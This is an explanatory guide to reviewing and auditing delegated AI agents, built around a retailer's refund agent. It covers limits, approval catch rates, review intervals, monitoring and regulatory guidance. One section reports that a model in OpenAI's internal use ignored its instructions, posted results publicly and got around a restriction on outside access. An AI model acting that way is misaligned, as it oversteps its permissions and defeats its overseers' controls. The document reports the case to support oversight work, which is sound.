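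Automatic expiry can do harm where people depend on the system. Bucci and colleagues want a system to refuse an action by default when it can't confirm the authority for it. They accept exceptions, such as emergency access, if someone has designed and justified them in advance.

The agent keeps working while managers decide what to change, so a sensible limit in the meantime is the stricter of the record and current practice. If the record allows €100 and the agent pays €150, the limit goes back to €100. If clerks check every small refund although the record doesn't require it, they keep checking.

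US bank regulators accept something similar for banks' statistical models. KPMG reads the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) as allowing a bank to use a model before validation is complete if it has an urgent business need and strict compensating controls. The guidance is only a parallel because it excludes generative and agentic AI, as *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) points out. It still suggests asking for an extra control and a reason for the urgency before letting an unproven system continue.

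### Past cases and retesting

A new limit does not help people whom the old practice harmed. The reviewer should list the affected cases, and the owner should decide how to remedy them. The reviewer can list these cases only if the logs are good enough to identify them.

A finding should stay open until someone repeats the test that produced it and gets an acceptable result. The Institute of Internal Auditors requires auditors to confirm that managers have carried out the agreed actions, and to choose follow-up tests according to the risk. ACCA's *A brief guide to follow up* recommends agreeing beforehand who may clear an action, and how to report an action that managers have completed but auditors still need to test over a period. A tester can check a changed setting in a minute but needs weeks to check whether people have changed a habit.

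Managers may also decide to accept a risk. The file should then show who accepted it, why and when. A long delay can amount to the same decision, so the internal audit standards require the head of audit to judge whether managers have accepted too much risk by not acting.

### How OpenAI withdrew and restored access

OpenAI went through most of these steps with a model designed to work on its own for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during limited internal use, the model was told to post some results only to the company's Slack. The instructions for the benchmark it was working on were to submit results publicly on GitHub. The model followed those instead and got around a restriction on outside access to do so.

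After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused internal access. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model further and added monitoring that can pause a session and alert the user. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access under continued monitoring and, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention.

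The order of these steps is worth copying, but the evidence for the result is thin because OpenAI assessed its own model and published no catch rate. One miss it rated as low severity was a command that timed out but would otherwise have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop on that machine. Reviewers who retest should rate such a miss by what the command could have done. OpenAI has since been adjusting the safeguards to interrupt users less, and each adjustment is a reason to test again.

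### Whether people can take the work back

Ending or suspending a delegation is realistic only if people can still do the work. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) raises the possibility that human control over AI is eroding the competence that such control requires. It cites a test of doctoral-level science questions on which experts score about 65% and the leading model about 94%. These scores suggest that experts will find AI harder to check, but they provide little evidence about whether a clerk forgets how to compare a return scan with an order.

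The retailer can measure how long refunds take without the agent by having the refunds team handle 40 requests twice a year without seeing the agent's proposals, and having someone else check the decisions. If each request takes five minutes instead of the planned three, the 2,000 weekly requests would take 167 hours, which would require more than four full-time employees instead of two and a half. Unless the retailer can find those people at short notice, Maas has less power to stop the agent than it seems, and the retailer should train staff before it delegates anything more.

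### The €150 limit

According to the interviews, a payments administrator raised the limit for the Easter rush at a shift supervisor's request, though neither had the authority to change it. They meant the increase to last two weeks but forgot to reverse it.

The case for ratifying €150 is better than it first appears. An experienced person from outside the team re-examines 200 of the 1,040 unapproved payments and finds that 14, or 7%, were wrong. That suggests about 73 wrong payments in all, which cost the retailer about €9,100 at an average of €125 each. But the approvers catch only about 15% of errors, so they would have stopped about 11 of the 73 and saved roughly €1,400 in 13 weeks.

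Maas decides against raising the written limit to €150. These figures show that the approval step is weak, but they don't show that €150 is safe. Approvers who caught 60% of errors would have saved about €5,500. Nobody has shown that the retailer can now afford to lose more than €100 on one mistaken refund. The IT department therefore restores the €100 limit the same day. Once the approval step works, Maas can propose €150 to the committee as a new delegation.

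Resetting the limit would not fix the root cause, because one administrator could raise it again. The payment service will now accept a change to the limit only after Maas confirms it. To close the finding, a tester tries to pay an unapproved €130 refund to an invented customer and to raise the limit without Maas's confirmation, and both attempts must fail. The reviewer then repeats the approval test on the next four weeks of payments and must find no breach.

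Customers who were owed their refunds keep them, because the missing approval was the retailer's fault. The retailer also writes off refunds it paid in error, unless there are signs of fraud. Wrong refusals matter more to customers. Five of the 62 requests that staff refused deserved payment, so the retailer pays those customers and apologises. Nobody has yet checked the requests that the agent refused by itself, so the reviewer adds a sample of them to the follow-up.

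### The approval step that misses most errors

Maas could bring practice back to the rule by telling approvers to read more carefully, but they would probably speed up again, since about 94% of the requests are correct. The retailer had already planned far more time per request than they took. Approvers can recognise most errors when they have no time pressure. They caught 9 of the 60 planted errors the first time and found 38 of the other 51 in an unhurried second review, for a total of 47, or 78%.

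She chooses to redesign the control. An automated check will compare each request above €100 with the order and the return scan. In a trial, it flagged 42 of the same 60 planted errors (70%) and one in ten of the correct requests. With 280 requests a week, that means about 38 flagged cases, which an experienced clerk can read in two hours. The other approvers continue to handle the rest. The expected catch rate is

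0.70 × 0.78 + 0.30 × 0.15 ≈ 0.59

or about 59%. This assumes that people recognise the flagged errors as easily as the others, and that approvers don't become even less careful once they know a check has already cleared their cases.

The retest will show whether that is true. Staff must stop at least 30 of 60 planted errors, all of them new because someone may have adjusted the check to catch the old ones. The step will pass more than nine times in ten if its real catch rate is 59%, but less than one time in ten if the rate is 40%. Until the retest is complete, a second clerk reads every approved refund above €250 (about 60 a week) before payment. The retest counts only the errors caught before that second reading.

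Two other findings hardly need a decision. IT removes the agent's unused permission to change customer details, and blocks payments to other cards once it has found how three of them got through. These are the main changes to the record:

| Field | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | €100.00 without approval, with no rule on who can change the setting | €100.00 without approval. The payment service changes the limit only after Maas confirms it. |
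| Required approvals | A trained member of the refunds team approves each refund above €100.00 | An experienced clerk decides flagged requests, and trained staff approve the others. Above €250.00, a second clerk also approves until the retest succeeds. |
| Conditions that suspend the delegation | Three conditions, including any payment to an account under fraud review | Adds any payment above €100.00 without a logged approval |
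| Review and expiry | The right to pay ends on 31 July 2026 | In force from 20 July 2026. The right to pay ends on 30 September 2026 unless the approval step has passed its retest and Maas signs a new version. |
| History | None | In weeks 14 to 26, the agent made 1,040 payments above €100.00 without the required approval. Nobody with authority had raised the limit. |

Maas can sign version 2 herself because it gives the agent no new authority. If the automated check is an AI system, it needs its own entry in the register.

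### The drafting tool missing from the register

Nine people in the complaints team have used an AI tool to draft replies since March, on a subscription that their manager claimed as an expense. They declared it under the amnesty. The retailer required the same four signatures for every AI tool, which usually took six weeks, and the manager had not wanted to wait.

A senior colleague from another team reads 59 randomly chosen replies that staff sent with the tool's help and finds no false statement or unauthorised promise, so the share of all such replies with either problem is probably below 5%. Staff had edited 48 of the drafts, so most people were evidently reading them. The weak point is that the team pasted customers' names and order details into the tool without a contract governing what the vendor may do with them.

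The committee ratifies the use of the tool, with conditions. The retailer moves the team to a business account with suitable data terms, and until then staff leave out anything that identifies a customer. The company's privacy officer asks the vendor to delete the earlier complaints and decides whether the law requires the retailer to notify anyone. In the new record, which expires after six months, the committee names the head of complaints as owner, sets the authority level at "draft" and notes that the team used the tool from March without authorisation.

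Here the rule was also part of the problem. The committee introduces a one-page form for tools that only draft text and receive no personal data, with an answer due within five working days. The complaints tool would not have qualified, because it handled customers' details, but many of the other unregistered uses probably will.

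## Setting the schedule and using existing audit and risk cycles

The refund agent's limit was wrong for 13 weeks because nobody compared the payment service with the delegation record until the half-yearly review. A daily comparison would have caught the change within hours, but few organisations have the resources to check everything every day. A sensible interval between checks depends on how often faults arise, how much damage they do each week and what a check costs.

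### How long a change goes unseen

Suppose someone can change a setting at any time and a reviewer checks it every *T* weeks. A change made just before a check comes to light almost at once, and one made just after it stays unseen for nearly *T* weeks. All the moments in between are equally likely, so the average is *T*/2. At 80 unauthorised payments a week, this gives:

| Interval between checks | Average time unseen | Payments on average | Payments at worst |
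|---|---|---|---|
| 26 weeks | 13 weeks | 1,040 | 2,080 |
| 13 weeks | 6.5 weeks | 520 | 1,040 |
| 4 weeks | 2 weeks | 160 | 320 |
| 1 week | half a week | 40 | 80 |

The retailer's change came halfway through the period, which is the average case. The figures also assume that every check finds the change. If a check has only an even chance of finding it, the reviewer misses it once on average, and the average time before it is found rises from half an interval to one and a half. With half-yearly reviews, that would let 3,120 payments through.

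A short calculation gives the cheapest interval. Let *c* be the cost of one check, *r* the number of unauthorised changes per week, and *L* the weekly loss from a change that nobody has found. Checks cost *c*/*T* a week, and unseen changes cost *rLT*/2 a week on average. The total is smallest when these two amounts are equal:

*T* = √(2*c* / *rL*)

Comparing the refund agent's settings with its record takes about an hour, which costs €50. The 80 unapproved payments a week included roughly €700 of wrong refunds. The redesigned approval step should stop 59% of those, so bypassing it would cost about €413 a week. If someone makes one unauthorised change a year, *r* is 1/52:

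*T* = √(2 × 50 / (413/52)) ≈ 3.5 weeks

A full review takes about 60 hours, or €3,000. If it were the only way to find such a change, the same formula would give an interval of about 27 weeks. It is therefore reasonable to compare settings every four weeks and do a full review every six months. The exact interval for the comparison matters little, because anything between two and six weeks costs at most a fifth more than the minimum.

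The value of *r* is a guess based on one event, but the best interval depends on its square root, so a bad guess has less effect. If changes are four times as common as guessed, the best interval only halves. A bigger problem is that changes don't come at random. The payments administrator raised the limit for the Easter rush, so the retailer should schedule comparisons for the weeks after Easter and Christmas, when temporary settings tend to stay in place after they are needed.

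The formula also needs the loss as a sum of money, which nobody can calculate for a system that wrongly rejects job applicants. No review interval protects against damage that happens within hours. If a fault made the agent wrongly pay out its full €15,000 a day, the retailer would lose €420,000 between two four-weekly checks. Spending caps, alarms and automatic suspension have to deal with faults like that.

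### Events that should bring a review forward

Some changes make it unwise to wait for the next planned date. COSO is a joint body of five accounting, finance and audit associations, and many companies use its framework for internal control. In COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026), the advice is to reassess risks before a significant change affects operations, and to update risk registers when models or settings change as well as once a year. For the refund agent, seven events should trigger an early review:

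| Event | How the reviewer learns of it | What to test early |
|---|---|---|
| New model | A version in the log that the owner hasn't accepted | Seeded errors and a sample of the agent's judgements |
| New tool or permission | The IT department's change requests | Permissions against the record |
| New vendor default | Release notes, and a new account without personal settings | Every limit or approval that relies on the default |
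| New owner | The personnel department's list of leavers and transfers | Unannounced questions and a stop drill |
| New use | The team, purchasing requests or unfamiliar case types in the log | Purpose and risk, as for a new delegation |
| Higher volume | More than 3,000 requests in a week | Cases per approver and the catch rate |
| Incident | Complaints, alarms or news from another user of the same product | The control that failed, and others like it |

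The middle column matters most, because a trigger is useless if the reviewer never hears about it. The personnel department knows when Ingrid Maas changes jobs, but it has no reason to tell the risk team unless the leavers' form includes a question about AI systems.

Vendors are harder to rely on. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, a lawyers' guide for banks, recommends contract terms on material changes to AI functions, incident reporting and audit rights. A large bank can probably get these terms, but a mid-sized retailer on a software company's standard contract often can't, so someone there has to read the release notes every month.

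An early review needs to cover only what the event could have affected. It shouldn't postpone the planned full review, because a steady run of small changes could then delay that review indefinitely.

### Estimating when quality will fall too far

Triggers work for sudden changes, but an AI system can also get slowly worse as products, customers and fraudsters change. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, derives a formula for how long such a system can run before a person has to step in. In plain terms, it divides the remaining quality margin by the speed at which quality declines:

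time to intervention = (sustainable quality − minimum quality − allowance for complexity) / loss of quality per period

The allowance for complexity accounts for how unpredictable the work is. An agent that always follows the same steps needs none, but one that chooses its own steps is harder to supervise well. Azevedo measures unpredictability in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss, and finds in simulations that each bit lowers quality by about two percentage points.

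His worked example is a software team's process with an AI generator, a reviewer, three parallel checks and a decision to merge. The process can sustain 86% correct output and needs at least 75%, a gap of 11 points. Its 2.3 bits of unpredictability reduce that gap by 4.6 points, which leaves a margin of 6.4 points. If quality falls by 1.2 points per period, the margin lasts about 5.3 periods (6.4 / 1.2).

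The formula gives an average time, and random variation would push more than half of such systems below the minimum sooner than that. In the paper's simulations, the formula also overestimated the time by about 20%. A review should therefore come well before the calculated date.

The formula makes strong assumptions. It assumes that every output is either right or wrong, quality declines at a steady rate, the parts of the process fail independently, and reviewers always catch the same share of errors. The last assumption did not hold for the refund approvers, whose catch rate depended heavily on time pressure. Azevedo tested the formula on simulated data generated from the same assumptions and on a reconstructed process, and says the work is not a study of a system in live use.

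Measuring the decline is also difficult. Suppose 94% of the refund agent's requests for approval are right, the retailer wants at least 90%, and the figure falls by half a point a month. With no allowance for complexity, the margin lasts eight months. But comparing two samples of 200 requests can reliably detect only a fall of nearly five points or more, so the agent could drop below 90% before the retailer could tell the decline from chance. The retailer would need larger samples or a wider margin.

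The paper's most useful advice is to measure the agent's work before people correct it. Azevedo uses the term "masking" for what happens when good reviewers keep the final results steady while the system they review gets worse. At the retailer, the redesigned approval step could hide such a decline from a manager who looked only at final payments. With a catch rate of 59%, the agent's error rate could double from 6% to 12%, and only about 5% of requests would end in a wrong payment, the same as before the redesign.

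### Whether continuous monitoring can replace reviews

A computer could run the approval test every night. After the change in week 14, it would have listed about 11 unapproved payments on the first evening. Even a check every four weeks looks slow by comparison, and some organisations may ask why they still need periodic reviews.

The case for continuous monitoring is strongest where systems change often. COSO considers it critical for generative AI because models, prompts and vendors' products change at short notice. In one of its case examples, a legal team's quarterly monitoring found that a vendor's update had made the team's contract-reading tool less accurate, and the team reversed the update within 24 hours. But with quarterly checks, a fault like this goes unnoticed for about six and a half weeks on average.

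The main objection is that an automatic test can check only rules that someone has already written. A nightly test of approvals would have passed every refund that a clerk approved without reading. It could not have found the complaints team's drafting tool, which had no record to test against. It also cannot determine whether the retailer still wants an agent to pay refunds, or whether €100 is still the right limit after prices have risen.

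Automatic tests can also fail without anyone noticing. If the nightly test reads the limit from the payment service instead of the delegation record, raising the setting to €150 raises the test's limit too, and no alarm goes off. False alarms are another weakness. If the retailer runs 20 tests a night on each of the 31 systems in its original register, and each test gives a false alarm once in 100 nights, staff will receive about six false alarms every night and will soon stop reading the alarms. COSO recommends that any rule that silences alarms have an expiry date, and that two people approve changes to what the monitoring looks for.

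COSO also recommends separate evaluations, because continuous monitoring can miss a gradual loss of accuracy. Its suggestions include tests on past and invented cases, sessions in which independent people challenge the system, simulated attacks, and reviews of how well people operate the controls. If any of these reveals a fault, someone should assess how severe and widespread it is, and tell the board if it is serious.

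This division of work seems right. The retailer should automate every test that a computer can run reliably and use the hours saved for questions that need a person. It should also test the monitoring. Every quarter, a tester can attempt an unapproved €130 refund to an invented customer and time how long the alarm takes to reach someone who can act on it.

### What existing cycles can carry

Most organisations already check access rights, vendors and financial controls on a fixed schedule. Adding AI delegation to these checks is cheaper than starting a separate programme, and people are more likely to keep doing it. Each cycle covers only part of the work:

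| Existing cycle | Usual rhythm | What it can carry | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access recertification, in which managers confirm who still needs which rights | Quarterly or half-yearly | Agents' accounts, keys and saved permissions | Whether anyone authorised what the agent does with them |
| Control testing for financial reporting | Yearly | Approvals and limits on payments | Harm that never reaches the accounts |
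| Risk and control self-assessment, in which teams rate their own risks | Yearly | The staff survey, workloads and workarounds | Faults that the team doesn't know about or won't admit |
| Vendor review | Yearly and at renewal | New features, defaults, models and contract terms | How staff use the product |
| Internal audit plan | Yearly | Seeded tests, unannounced questions and stop drills | Most systems in any one year |
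| Management review under ISO/IEC 42001 | Usually yearly | The decision to keep, change or end a delegation | Anything that nobody puts on the agenda |

Small changes to the forms make these cycles more useful. A manager who sees only "refund agent: may edit customer database" will probably confirm the right. If the form also shows that the record forbids such edits and that the agent has never made one, the manager has a good reason to remove the right.

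Control testing for financial reporting needs more care when an AI system is part of the control. COSO distinguishes between relying on AI and using it. If the retailer's new automated check matches refunds to return scans, and managers accept those matches as proof that the control works, they are relying on AI. They then need to record the prompt, settings and model version, why they chose their sample, and how they resolved exceptions. If a clerk repeats the matching on a sample and documents the result, less evidence may be enough. COSO also lists "threshold creep" among the risks of automated transactions, which fits the unauthorised €150 limit.

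ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Clause 9.2 requires internal audits at planned intervals, by objective and impartial auditors, to check whether the organisation follows the standard and its own rules. Clause 9.3 requires top management to review the AI management system at planned intervals, using audit and monitoring results and the status of earlier actions. Neither clause specifies how long the intervals should be.

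The management review is the best place to ask whether a delegation is still wanted, because the people attending can end it. But the clause covers the management system as a whole, so a meeting could satisfy it without discussing the refund agent. The retailer should list every high-risk delegation by name on the agenda and include ending it as an option.

### Keeping the auditors independent

Internal audit shouldn't take on the whole task, even though its staff know how to test controls. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' standards, auditors shouldn't give assurance on work they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. If the head of audit runs an activity, someone outside the audit team has to oversee any assurance on it. The institute's AI auditing framework applies the three lines model to AI, so auditors can advise on an AI project but shouldn't own it or operate its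 controls.

If an auditor compares the agent's settings with its record every four weeks, and managers rely on the auditor to catch changes, the auditor has become part of the control. The risk team should do the routine comparisons and reviews, and internal audit should test whether the risk team does them well. For example, an auditor can repeat one finished review using the original logs and see whether the findings match.

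The standards also require the head of audit to base the audit plan on a risk assessment done at least once a year, and to revise the plan when risks change. A retailer that wants a seeded test in June should ask for it the previous autumn, while the auditors are still dividing up their hours.

### What American bank regulators expect

Banks have validated statistical models for decades, but their rules no longer set a standard interval for doing so. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced SR 11-7, which had called for a review of each model at least once a year. Under SR 26-2, the timing of validation depends on the model's purpose and method, how often the bank changes it and what data are available.

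The new guidance is also looser in its scope and enforcement. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators won't criticize a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. The Federal Reserve does keep "effective challenge", meaning criticism from independent experts with enough standing to get things changed. Internal audit judges whether the bank's practices are rigorous and effective and whether people follow the policies, but it generally shouldn't repeat the validation. The retailer's auditors would check the risk team in much the same way.

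SR 26-2 doesn't cover generative and agentic AI, so banks have to rely on their general risk management for it. The OCC, which regulates America's national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that it and two other agencies would issue a request for information on banks' use of such AI "in the near future". In June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described the request as planned, and there was no clear sign of it by mid-November. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation has published a separate request, which FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* shows is about IT examinations.

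Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported in October that regulators had started asking banks directly what limits they place on agents, who approves the agents' actions and how the banks can shut the agents down. The OCC's framework for bank examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), followed on 4 November. Its title is the US government's new term for AI, and the framework covers the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out.

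The framework doesn't set a review interval either. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, examiners may look for "scope drift" and may expect more frequent or deeper audits of systems that are highly autonomous, change rapidly or have serious consequences. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that one-time validation may not be enough when vendors, prompts or models change.

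The OCC's supervisory framework for banks supports using existing audit and risk cycles. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework supplements existing risk practices and that examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. The framework creates no new duties, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. It doesn't bind a retailer, but one of the examples is useful for ranking a retailer's systems. A simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

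### One year at the retailer

By October 2026, the retailer has dealt with most of the 28 unregistered AI uses. It has registered 21, ended three and not yet decided on four, so the register now has 52 entries. Four of these are high-risk because they can pay money or strongly affect someone's job or credit. This is the plan for 2027:

| When | Task | Line | Evidence on file | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
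| Every four weeks | Compare the settings of the four high-risk systems, and any changes since the last check, with their records | Second | Dated exports and a list of differences | 52 |
| January and July | Recertify the access rights of all AI systems | First, with IT | Each right confirmed or removed, with a name and reason | 20 |
| February | Self-assessment: staff survey, and a one-page check by the owner of each of the 48 other systems | First; second rechecks ten | Survey results, owners' answers and rechecks | 74 |
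| February and August | Decide 40 refund requests without the agent | First | Time taken and errors found | 12 |
| March and September | Review the refund agent in full | Second | Record version, tests, samples and decisions | 120 |
| April | Review AI vendors | Second, with purchasing | Defaults, model versions and contract changes | 24 |
| May, June and October | Review the other three high-risk systems in full, one each month | Second | As for the refund agent | 180 |
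| June and July | Run a seeded test, question owners without notice and hold stop drills | Third | Planted cases, answers and times | 50 |
| October | Test refund controls for financial reporting | Third | Samples and exceptions | 16 |
| November | Decide whether to keep, change or end each high-risk delegation | Senior management | Minutes with reasons | 24 |
| December | Report to the board and plan next year's audits | Third | The report and the audit plan | 8 |
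| After a trigger | Review early | Second | The event and the affected tests | 60 |

The total is 640 hours, or about 40% of one full-time job. Full reviews take almost half of those hours. If the retailer has to cut hours, it should first review stable systems less often and keep the four-weekly comparison, which finds unauthorised changes in the fewest hours. It should also save some of the 60 early-review hours until December, because the Christmas season brings extra volume and temporary settings.

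The owners of the 48 other systems check their own systems, and the risk team rechecks only a random ten. If five of the 48 owners gave wrong answers, the sample would include at least one of them about 70% of the time. The retailer accepts the roughly 30% chance of missing all five because most of these systems only read or draft, but a wrong answer in the sample is a reason to recheck the rest.

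### A firm without internal audit

A firm with 25 employees and five AI tools can't maintain three lines. It can still make sure that nobody checks their own system, for instance by having the bookkeeper review the sales team's agent and the sales manager review the bookkeeper's. About 30 hours a year are enough for a basic version:

| Task | Who does it | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Compare settings with the records every month | For each system, a colleague who doesn't own it | 6 |
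| Test the riskiest system twice a year | Someone who neither owns nor uses it | 8 |
| Ask all staff what they use AI for | A director | 2 |
| Plant 20 errors among the cases that people approve | Someone outside the approving team | 4 |
| Stop the riskiest system in a drill | Its owner, with an observer | 1 |
| Repeat some of the tests independently | An outside accountant or a reviewer from another firm | 8 |
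| Decide which delegations to keep | The directors | 1 |

Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate of the catch rate, but it can be enough to act on. If staff catch all 20, the firm can be 95% confident that the real rate is above 86%. If they catch ten, the real rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%, and even 73% is too low for an approval the firm relies on to stop large wrong payments.

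The outside day is the easiest item to drop, but probably the one the firm most needs. In a company this small, the person who checks the director's favourite tool depends on the director for a salary. An outsider can report that the tool doesn't work and not risk losing their job.

### One page for the board

The board needs to know whether the controls work, so a report that lists only completed reviews would add to the ritual described earlier. The retailer's first report, from October 2026, fits on one page:

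| Measure | July 2026 | October 2026 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known AI uses with a delegation record | 31 of 59 | 52 of 56 | All |
| Refunds above €100 paid without the required approval | 1,040 in 26 weeks | 0 in 10 weeks | 0 |
| Planted errors that approvers stopped | 9 of 60 | 34 of 60 | At least 30 of 60 |
| Time to stop the refund agent, including queued payments | More than an hour | 11 minutes | 15 minutes |
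| Owners of high-risk systems who could explain a recent case without notice | Not tested | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Findings closed after a successful retest | 0 of 12 | 9 of 12 | All by December |

Below the table, the report lists what is still wrong or unknown. The July estimate put the retailer's AI uses at 70 or more, so about 11 may still be missing from every list. Nobody has independently tested the 48 lower-risk systems. Approvers still miss about 43% of planted errors, even though the approval step passed its retest. One owner could not explain how her system ranks job applicants, and her deputy will answer for it until she can.

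The report ends with two decisions for the board: whether to approve the 640 hours for 2027, and whether the four AI uses without a record may continue until December or must stop now. The head of internal audit presents the report, because Maas and the other owners would be reporting on their own work. The board records its reasons in the minutes so that next year's reviewer can check whether they still hold.
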